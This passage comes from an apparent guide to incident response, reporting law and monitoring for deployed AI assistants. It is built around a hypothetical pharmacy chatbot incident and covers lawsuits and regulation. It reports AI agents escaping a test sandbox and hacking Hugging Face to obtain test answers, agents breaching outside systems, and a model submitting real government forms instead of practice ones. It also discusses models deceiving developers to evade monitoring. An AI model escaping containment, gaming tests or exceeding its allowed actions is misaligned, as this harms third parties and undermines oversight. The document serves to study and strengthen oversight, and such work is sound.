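When a failure does several kinds of damage, OWASP scores each from 1 to 4 and uses the highest. Suppose a leak scores 4 for data, 2 for its effect on the service and 1 for three other kinds of damage. The incident is critical, even though the average is only 1.8. Using the highest score can exaggerate severity, because a nervous scorer can imagine how almost any question about medicine could lead to a 4. The pharmacy should therefore score what happened or could easily have happened, and change the score as it learns more.

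### From triage to closure

Every warning needs a named person to decide whether it is an incident. In CoSAI's example role table, an incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and the legal team is accountable for what the company tells outsiders. The pharmacy could make a duty manager its incident commander, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The duty manager would confirm that the failure is real, give it a provisional severity, and call in a pharmacist and an engineer.

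Before changing anything, the engineer saves a copy of the evidence. CoSAI recommends this order because containment can destroy evidence, for example when staff clear an assistant's memory. The copy has to include the original output because, as Microsoft points out, the same prompt may produce a different output later. In the painkiller case, the pharmacy saves the exchange, the leaflet the search returned, and the versions and threshold recorded in its log. It also suspends deletion of the stored text. If copying will take hours, the pharmacy should save the settings and the known exchanges, then contain the failure without waiting to copy the rest.

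Staff could tighten the threshold, switch off the leaflet search or roll back the model, but each works only for some causes, and on the first afternoon nobody knows the cause. Holding every answer about missed doses until a pharmacist approves it is slower for customers but works whatever the cause. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend having a way to block or stop an agent already built, since an engineer who has to write the code during an incident won't meet a 15-minute deadline.

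OWASP's example deadlines for a critical incident are 15 minutes to contain it, four hours to remove the root cause and eight hours to restore the service. Four hours is too short to repair many guardrail faults. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, and even Sangfor's automated updates took 16 to 24 hours. The pharmacy should set a strict deadline for containment and allow longer for the repair.

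Staff then look for other affected customers. They search past exchanges for the same wording, then for similar questions, and read the matches. To do this, they need the stored text and restricted access to the records that connect session tokens to accounts. OWASP also recommends tracing which decisions and other systems relied on the bad output. For example, if the assistant's advice went into customers' medication notes, correcting the chat would leave the error in the notes.

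A pharmacist then contacts the customers, starting with those in the most danger. The message should tell them what was wrong with the answer and what to do now, because an apology for "a technical issue" would not make someone who had doubled her dose any safer.

Once customers are safe, the team looks for the root cause without trying to assign blame. CoSAI recommends holding the review within one or two weeks of resolving the incident and giving each follow-up action an owner and a deadline. The pharmacy can lift the hold once a tested fix is live, and close the incident once it has contacted the affected customers and finished the follow-up actions. If it closes the incident as soon as the new classifier works, the remaining actions may never get done.

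### A completed report

Suppose the popular video that teaches customers a new phrasing appears on Monday 2 November 2026. Over the following week the guardrail misses 1,000 violations that use it, in addition to its usual misses. The painkiller answer on 3 November is one of them. The pharmacy's report, which uses OWASP's template with a few additions, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
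| ID and title | INC-31: Missed-dose phrasing gets past dosing rule |
| Detected | Alarm on 5 November, 18:00 UTC; first read on 9 November, 15:50 |
| Description | From 3 to 9 November, customers used a phrasing from a video, and the assistant gave them personal dosing advice |
| Affected system | Web assistant; model release of 1 October; prompt 31; output check 5, rule D2, threshold 0.70; policy 12 |
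| Impact | 1,000 missed violations affecting 870 customers; 45 customers received an unsafe dose; one needed hospital treatment and has recovered |
| Severity | 4: the danger was still spreading when staff read the alarm |
| Causes | The output check's training data had almost no missed-dose questions; the judge caught only about one in ten of these violations; nobody was responsible for reading the alarm mailbox |
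| Detection method | CUSUM alarm on confirmed violations, then a call from a branch pharmacist |
| Immediate actions | 15:58: engineer saved settings and suspended deletion; 16:05: duty manager held all missed-dose answers for approval |
| People notified | 45 customers by telephone, 825 by message; medical director; legal team |
| Response team | Duty manager (commander), senior pharmacist, guardrail engineer |
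| Next steps | Release version 6 (guardrail team, 30 November); send alarms to the duty telephone (operations, 12 November) |
| Attachments | Guardrail records for all 1,000 exchanges; list of search terms; reviewers' labels |
| Status | Open; hold remains in place until version 6 passes its tests |

To count the violations, staff searched about 232,000 passed exchanges from that week and found 1,400 that resembled the phrasing. Reading them took about 23 hours, and 1,000 turned out to be violations. Staff also read a random 3,000 of the other exchanges and found no violations. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 230 more, some of them from customers who had reworded the trick. The report should include that limit, or a manager may assume the pharmacy has contacted everyone affected.

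A better classifier wouldn't have fixed this failure. The CUSUM chart worked as designed and raised its alarm on the third day of the rise. Of the 1,000 missed violations, 180 had occurred by the end of that day and 820 occurred over the next four days, before the hold took effect. A drill would probably have exposed the unread mailbox. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend drills, and CoSAI suggests discussing a practice scenario every quarter.

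### What enhanced reporting adds

A basic process produces a report only when somebody gets hurt. Enhanced reporting also covers near misses. Hoefer argues that these can reveal what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident reveals a single failure.

The pharmacy can't write up all 1,800 violations that its guardrail catches each month, and most are routine. A workable rule is to report a violation as a near miss if it could have had serious consequences and only one safeguard, or luck, prevented them. A dangerously high dose that the model recommended for a child and the output check blocked would qualify, but a blocked request for another customer's address might not if the model would have refused it anyway.

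Attaching the guardrail's records to a report lets an engineer check the written account against scores, versions and times, and makes reports easier to compare. Suppose staff file 60 near misses in three months, and in 15 of them the search tool returned the leaflet for the right medicine at the wrong strength. Fifteen such cases are a good reason to repair the search tool before a customer gets hurt, even if each one alone might look like bad luck.

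People won't file such reports if they expect punishment. OWASP recommends an anonymous channel, and CoSAI recommends reviews that focus on faults in the system rather than individuals. In the pharmacy's case, writing that "the duty manager ignored the alarm" would be unfair and hide the real problem, which was that alarms went to a mailbox nobody was assigned to read. Managers should also avoid setting a target for fewer near misses, because staff could meet it by reporting less. A rise in reported near misses may just mean that staff trust the process.

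Candid reports carry a legal risk. Hoefer notes that a record of what failed, and when engineers knew, could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps prevent the next incident. But a company that responds by writing less down would have trouble learning from the failure or showing that it acted responsibly. It is better to separate established facts from guesses in the report and to involve lawyers early, without letting them remove the causes from it.

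### Flagged conversations in lawsuits against OpenAI

Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of failing to act on warnings it had. OpenAI disputes some of the allegations in the accounts below, and none of the accounts is a court's finding.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with over 50 percent confidence and 23 with over 90 percent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. Courthouse News reports that they also allege an image he sent on the day he died scored zero for self-harm risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* describes their argument that OpenAI could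 have stopped the conversations or sent messages to human reviewers.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards to increase engagement, according to a *News Alert* (2025). The amendment changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). That reply addresses what the model wrote and what caused the death, but leaves open whether the flags should have reached a person.

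If the alleged scores are right, they show the weakness of judging each message separately. A classifier can rate a single image harmless when its input doesn't include the hundreds of earlier flags. An operator can keep a running total for each account and send the whole conversation to a reviewer when the total passes a limit. A zero score on the latest message then wouldn't cancel the earlier warnings.

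In the second case, people did review the warning. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. In June 2025 OpenAI had flagged the shooter's conversations about gun violence. It banned the account but did not alert the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. It alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police but Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases that claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report.

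The province says that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). That is hard to judge from outside, because about eight months passed between the flag and the shooting, and what the police could have done depends on how specific the messages were. The province's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the government the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Altman has apologised publicly, but the province alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

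Banning an account ends a policy violation on the platform, but it doesn't make anyone else safer if the user is planning violence. An operator should therefore treat the ban and the decision whether to warn someone as separate steps, each with a named decision-maker. If a senior manager overrules the safety staff, the record should include their recommendation and the reason for rejecting it.

A third plaintiff, called Doe in the court papers, says she reported a ChatGPT user who was stalking her. She alleges that OpenAI acknowledged her report as "extremely serious and troubling" but took no follow-up action, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. When an organisation acknowledges a report in this way, it should set a deadline for a decision.

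### How much to escalate

An organisation that responds to cases like these by passing every alarming conversation to the police could report far more innocent people than dangerous ones. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, ten of whom are planning serious violence, and a classifier catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging only 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people along with the nine. Police might visit novelists, frightened teenagers and people in a mental health crisis, and some of those visits could end badly.

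Human review can remove most false alarms before they reach the police. If trained reviewers pass on 90 percent of the real threats and 1 percent of the false alarms, the police receive about 108 reports, eight of them real. That may be a reasonable burden on the police when lives are at stake. However, at 20 minutes a case, the review would take more than 3,300 hours, and employees would read the private conversations of 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong.

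Privacy may matter even more in self-harm cases, because people may stop confiding in a service that could report them. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy, according to Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"*. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* quotes Shelby Rowe, a suicide-prevention expert, who doubts that AI can recognise distress well enough to respond properly but warns that human moderation raises privacy concerns.

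These drawbacks are a reason to use different thresholds for different responses. Showing a user a crisis line reveals nothing about them to anyone else, so the operator can do it on weak evidence. A trained reviewer should see conversations when the evidence is stronger or when weaker flags accumulate on one account. Contacting the police should require a person to judge that a threat is serious and credible, but not to be certain of it. The Raine and Tumbler Ridge allegations are good reasons to escalate more cases to trained reviewers, but weaker reasons to send flags to the police automatically.

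Sending more cases to review helps only if reviewers can keep up. If 160 cases arrive each day and the team can read 100, the backlog reaches 1,800 cases after 30 days. A team that reads cases in order of arrival would then take 18 days to reach a new one. Reviewers should take the most severe cases first, and the operator should hire more reviewers or narrow the criteria for flagging before the queue gets that long.

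The operator also needs to know which warnings its staff wrongly dismissed. A second reviewer can read a random sample of the cases the first reviewer closed, without seeing the first decision. If the second reviewer would have escalated several, the escalation criteria are too strict, too vague or hard to apply under pressure. The operator can then correct them before a dismissed warning turns out to be real.

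## Reporting incidents to providers, regulators and the public

The pharmacy's report on its missed-dose failure, INC-31, covers 870 customers, 45 of whom received an unsafe dose. The model's provider could use the report to look for the same fault elsewhere, and a regulator or another pharmacy could learn from it, but few laws would require the pharmacy to send it to anyone. The newest AI reporting laws mostly apply to companies that build very powerful models, and older laws cover only some of the ways an assistant can fail.

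### Whom an ordinary operator tells

The pharmacy has already contacted the affected customers it could find. It should next tell the provider, which may be able to correct the model and can check whether other operators have the same problem. The message should include the provider's request IDs, the model release, the times and a few rewritten questions with the customers' details removed. It should also say which guardrail missed the answers, since the provider can't repair a check that the pharmacy runs itself.

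If the assistant had instead shown one customer another customer's address, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would probably treat it as a personal data breach. The pharmacy would have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk was high, the pharmacy would also have to tell the people whose data had leaked. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation when the EU amended its AI law in July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

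INC-31 is not a data breach, because nobody's information reached the wrong person. Dosing advice that put a customer in hospital may therefore start no legal deadline, even though a leaked delivery address can start a three-day one. A health regulator might still require a report, depending on national rules about medicines and whether the assistant counts as a medical device. That classification depends largely on what the company says the software is for. The pharmacy should settle these questions before launch, because there will be little time for legal research after an incident.

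Telling the public is mostly optional. The pharmacy can publish its own account or submit one to a public incident database.

### The AI reporting laws

The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The hospital case could well qualify, but the reporting duty in Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A chatbot that answers questions about orders and medicines is not obviously one of them.

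The assistant could become high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needed outside approval. Even then, Article 73 would require reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. Harm to a patient's health would fall under the separate rules for medical devices.

The Act also has its own definition of "provider", which covers any company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The pharmacy chain would probably be the provider of its assistant under this definition, even though another company supplies the model.

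Article 73's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems has applied since August 2026, but it has little practical effect yet because no system is legally high-risk until the rules defining that category take effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

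Since August 2025, a second EU rule has required companies that supply general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most powerful ones, to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports, which are not admissions of wrongdoing. The Commission published a reporting template to go with the code in November 2025.

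In the United States, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than about 10²⁶ calculations. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The definition has four categories:

- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
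- A catastrophic risk materialises. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
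|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The company that markets the system or puts it into service under its own name | Serious incidents | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk (since August 2025) | The company that supplies the model | Serious incidents; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
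| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
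| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |

Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, a statement by the bill's sponsor, gives the recipients and deadlines for Illinois. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date and the office for New York.

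California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, starting when they discover it. New York allows only 72 hours, but according to the governor's memo in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), that period starts when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred. A developer that took three weeks after discovering an incident to make that determination could miss California's deadline and still meet New York's.

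The EU reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of the incident, and that date can also be unclear. The pharmacy's alarm went off on 5 November, but nobody read it until 9 November. A regulator might accept the later date, or might argue that a company shouldn't gain four days by ignoring its own alarm. The pharmacy should record both times. Article 73 also lets a company send an incomplete report first and the rest later, so a company doesn't need a full explanation to meet the deadline.

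The American laws don't apply to the pharmacy, because it didn't train a frontier model. They probably wouldn't require the model's provider to report INC-31 either, because the failure seriously injured far fewer than 50 people and a wrong answer to a customer's question isn't a loss of control in any ordinary sense. In the EU, the provider of a sufficiently powerful model might have to report it, because one customer was harmed seriously enough to need hospital treatment. But the provider can't see what happened to that customer after the chat, so it can report the harm only if the pharmacy passes the information on.

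### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-known test of these laws arose from an internal evaluation at OpenAI, not from a deployed application. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Researchers had turned off the classifiers that block such activity in the public product and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access.

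Arnold and Llerena recount that the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. Because OpenAI had deliberately switched those guardrails off, the case provides no evidence about how well they work in use. It does test whether a reporting law covers a serious event that injures nobody.

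Three of the four American categories require death, injury or enormous damage, which leaves only deception. Arnold and Llerena think the agents may have deceived OpenAI by using stolen answers, but the agents may simply have tried everything available without hiding it. The exception for tests is also arguable, because OpenAI designed this test to bring out hacking skills in a controlled environment and did not plan an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and most improvements in a model's abilities also raise the possible harm to some degree.

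Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the case "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI published details anyway and gave outside investigators limited access. The investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew at the time.

Arnold and Llerena object to laws that make reporting depend on whether a model was deceptive or what an event implies about catastrophic risk, because a developer often can't tell until someone has investigated. They would prefer a requirement to report events that could teach the government or the public a lot, such as an unexpected security failure or a sign of advanced hacking ability. A developer could then report, on the first day, that its model had entered another company's systems, and determine later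 whether the model had been deceptive.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, say the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the intrusion, because nobody died or was injured and there was no serious harm to property, critical infrastructure or fundamental rights. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

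It is also unclear whether the Act applied at all. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI planned a laboratory test, but its agents turned part of it into a real attack. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations.

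A later case suggests that companies still don't know what the EU's reporting threshold is, or disagree with the Commission about it. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

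### Voluntary disclosures in autumn 2026

Much of what the public learned that autumn came from the companies themselves, sometimes late. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

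In October Anthropic disclosed that it had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, and that the model had submitted the real form instead. The practice page hadn't loaded, so the model found the real one on the State Department's site. According to Hoefer, it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

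A reporting deadline would have helped much more in some of these cases than in others. In the Australian case, a 72-hour limit would have removed most of the month's delay. But most of the delay over the false tip to the Philadelphia police came before Anthropic had noticed the tip. No deadline could have started by then, so only better monitoring would have shortened that part of the delay.

Within days of Anthropic's disclosures, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, demanded that developers report any incident with their models immediately and promptly repair the damage, Hoefer writes. It then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches and hacks. The guide from NIST, NSA and CISA followed the next day, with voluntary channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the agencies. According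 to Fischer and Presta, no federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases, so the task force's demand carried no clear statutory penalty.

When disclosure is voluntary, companies also have a reason to stay quiet. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that volunteers information draws more scrutiny than one that doesn't. Someone counting disclosures might conclude that Anthropic had more accidents than a rival, when Anthropic may only have looked harder for them and disclosed more.

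### Proposals for wider reporting

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that current laws do too little to ensure that incidents are reported. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government testers. It recommends that developers report near misses, and that the rules cover incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases, including near misses.

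The brief also recommends rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an action to a particular agent. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and other companies would then receive the lessons. EU law requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an existing, limited agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it found the details of how members use the agreement unclear.

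These proposals would still not cover the pharmacy. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that laws based on the computing power used in training overlook agents, whose danger also depends on how freely they act, where they are used and what tools they have. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from one device to the next. The developer of such a model usually can't observe what people do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy a model.

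By their criteria, the pharmacy's assistant would be a mixed case because it has little freedom to act and few tools, but answers questions about medicines, where a mistake can put someone in hospital. A law based on training compute would not cover the same mistake if the pharmacy built its assistant on a small open model.

Matias and Zhang also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for achieving a goal, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. Investigators should therefore check a model's explanation of its own behaviour against the logs. Matias and Zhang call for standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows. Without such standards, reports from different companies would be hard to compare.

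Companies have reason to fear wider reporting, because a candid account of a failure can help someone sue them. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, rules that would give a company some legal protection if it reported early and honestly. A safe harbour that covered everything in a report could let a company escape responsibility for harm by reporting it. A narrower one might stop a regulator from fining a company on the basis of its own near-miss report but still let injured customers sue.

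Trade secrets raise a similar difficulty, which California has dealt with by exempting incident reports from its public-records law. Officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text of the law at Counsel Stack. These recipients may get redacted copies (CalMatters, 2025). Starting on 1 January 2027, the state's emergency office must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. Other developers may learn little from it if the reporting threshold is so high that hardly anyone files.

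Lowering the reporting threshold could produce more reports than anyone can read. The pharmacy's staff might file 60 near misses in three months. If a thousand similar operators sent theirs to a regulator, it would receive 20,000 a month. At half an hour each, reading them would take more than 60 full-time employees. If the operators' internal severity scales were loose, most of those employees would spend their days on minor failures.

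This is a good argument against making every operator report every minor case, but a much weaker one against collecting near misses from the few companies that build frontier models. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports and allowing companies to combine and anonymise cases. If each of the thousand operators sent one summary per quarter, the regulator would receive about 330 a month and could ask for the full record when a summary looked worrying. Only incidents that caused serious harm, or an immediate danger of it, would need a separate report within days.

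Attackers can also learn from reports. If the pharmacy published the exact missed-dose phrasing before releasing version 6, people who had never seen the video could use that phrasing on other assistants. The pharmacy can avoid much of this risk by telling its provider at once and publishing the wording after the repair. But another operator's guardrail may still have the same gap by then, so the provider should warn its other customers before the pharmacy publishes. Arnold and Llerena also want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies, but secrecy rules in some states make this harder for certain kinds of report.

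CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed a hybrid system that would combine these ideas. It would have compulsory reports for defined incidents, voluntary reports for others, a simple channel for the public and an independent agency to investigate significant cases. The public channel could be especially useful for applications like the pharmacy's, since a customer's doctor may know about a harm that neither the pharmacy nor the provider has discovered. California and New York already let the public report critical safety incidents, but the high threshold would exclude almost anything a patient or doctor is likely to see.

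### What public databases can and cannot show

People without access to confidential reports can study AI failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms. Its numbering reached 1,697 in September 2026. We can't use it to calculate how often AI systems fail, because it doesn't record how many people used them without trouble. A product with ten entries may be dangerous, or it may just have millions of users and attract reporters.

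The database depends heavily on news stories and official announcements, and its entries vary widely. Of five on its front page that month, two concerned police officers who used licence-plate readers to track women. The others involved sexual deepfakes, a knife attack that the attacker reportedly used ChatGPT to plan, and a medical transcription tool that falsely recorded an Australian patient as a user of psychedelic mushrooms. A total count of such incidents has no clear meaning because it combines failures of AI systems, such as the transcription error, with misuse of systems that can be working correctly, such as the licence-plate readers.

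The date an entry was added can mislead too. One of the licence-plate entries, added to the database in September 2026, relied on a news story from October 2022. A chart of entries by date added would show a rise in 2026 unrelated to events that year. News coverage also favours cases with a victim willing to talk, an arrest or a famous company. An answer that a guardrail blocked just in time rarely makes the news, so the database contains few near misses even though it accepts them.

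The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that also gathers incidents from news coverage, so it has many of the same gaps in coverage. The OECD's common reporting framework sets out standard information for an incident report, such as what happened, which system was involved and who suffered harm. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 aligns with both the monitor and the framework.

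If regulators in several countries used the same fields, researchers could compare their reports without guessing whether "affected users" meant people who saw an answer or people harmed by it. Companies could still fail to notice or admit failures, and countries using the same form could still report very different totals if they counted different events as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, which most laws leave out.

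For an operator, the databases are most useful as a source of tests. A pharmacist who reads about the false drug record could check a sample of exchanges to see whether the pharmacy's assistant ever writes unconfirmed information into a customer's notes. The pharmacy can also submit INC-31 once version 6 is live. Another operator could then test its own assistant with questions about missed doses, without waiting for press coverage of the customer who went to hospital.

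## How monitoring is kept from lapsing

Monitoring can stop without any visible failure, because the pharmacy's assistant keeps answering customers whether or not anyone reads a sample. In INC-31, the alarm went to a mailbox that nobody was assigned to read.

Monitoring can also lapse gradually. In the launch month, the guardrail engineer checks the dashboard every day and two pharmacists label samples, because a senior manager keeps asking for the results. By month three, the engineer has moved to another product, and her successor has the dashboard but doesn't know which numbers indicate a problem. In month five, a branch that is short of staff takes the pharmacists back. The charts still update, and the company can truthfully tell a customer that it monitors the assistant.

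Much of what practitioners told Rao and colleagues fits this pattern. Several described cost as a barrier, particularly when a person has to review the output, and some said organisations may skip monitoring because of it. Others had trouble hiring experts or training existing staff, and one warned that a shortage leads to "blind spots and overconfidence". Customers may not want to pay for monitoring as an extra feature, while developers gain from moving fast. Paperwork also slows the work, and one participant described waiting months for a field study to be approved or for a new employee to start.

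Participants also mentioned the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. At the pharmacy, this would mean studying how often the guardrail activates and neglecting the exchanges it lets through. These comments come from workshop notes, so they show what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitoring lapses.

### A schedule with names and hours

Rao and colleagues leave open how often an operator should monitor, and whether to do so on a fixed schedule or in response to events. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?"

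How often to check depends on how much harm can build up between checks. In the last four days before the pharmacy acted on INC-31, the guardrail missed about 205 violations a day that used the new phrasing. At that rate, about 200 violations would get through before a daily check found the problem, and about 1,400 before a weekly check did. Anything that can change suddenly and hurt people needs a daily check, while the precision of a rule about refunds can be checked in the monthly review.

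The pharmacy's plan could fit on one page. The hours below are based on one minute to judge each exchange, half an hour to write up each near miss, a 30-day month and one release a month.

| How often | Task | Owner | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Activation counts, checks that failed to run, CUSUM alarm | Duty manager | 0 until an alarm |
| Daily | Read 26 passed exchanges that the judge flagged | Senior pharmacist | 13 |
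| Weekly | Read a quarter of the month's 2,000 random passed exchanges | Review pharmacist | 33 |
| Weekly | Read a quarter of the month's 400 random activations | Review pharmacist | 7 |
| Weekly | Send the assistant 200 fixed questions and read the 30 answers that changed most | Guardrail engineer, with the senior pharmacist | 2 |
| Monthly | Label 5 percent of the exchanges again without seeing the first label | Pharmacist from another branch | 3 |
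| Monthly | Read 60 planted test cases, mixed into the queues above | Review pharmacist | 1 |
| Monthly | Write up about 20 near misses | Duty manager | 10 |
| Monthly | Hold a one-hour review with four people | Medical director | 4 |
| After each change | Read about 300 exchanges on which the old and new versions disagree | Senior pharmacist | 5 |
| Every six months | Relabel 500 test cases and spend two days trying to break the guardrail | Guardrail engineer | 4 |
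| **Total** | | | **82** |

That is about half of one full-time job. At an assumed $70 an hour, it comes to $5,740 a month, or roughly 0.6 cents per exchange.

The plan should name a person and a deputy for each task, since no one may take responsibility for a task assigned to "the AI team". An owner who changes jobs should hand the task over in writing to a named successor.

The random sample of passed exchanges is the only routine task that can reveal violations that both the guardrail and the judge fail to recognise. It is also where a manager looking for savings will naturally start, because it takes 40 percent of the hours and will find nothing in two months out of three. Cutting the monthly sample from 2,000 exchanges to 500 would save 25 hours. But after a year in which the sample found no violations, the upper limit on missed violations would be about 500 a month instead of about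 120.

An incident can use up the routine monitoring hours without anyone deciding to cut them. The searches for INC-31 took about 73 hours of reading. If that time comes out of the 82 routine hours, the pharmacy has little time left to look for other failures. It should therefore fund incident work separately and keep the routine hours in the medical director's budget, where the manager responsible for the assistant's growth can't reassign them. The monthly report should also say how many exchanges staff read, because finding no violations is much weaker evidence if they read only 640 of the planned 2,000.

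### Events that force a retest

The plan also lists events that require a retest whatever the date, such as a new model release or a video that teaches customers a trick for getting past the guardrails, because their timing can't be known when the schedule is set.

| Event | What the pharmacy tests |
|---|---|
| New model release | The 200 fixed questions, the permanent regression set, and the old and new versions against each other |
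| New prompt | The same questions and regression set, including subjects the change wasn't meant to affect |
| New or altered tool | Questions that make the assistant use it, with correct, missing and misleading results |
| New policy | An old sample, labelled under both versions |
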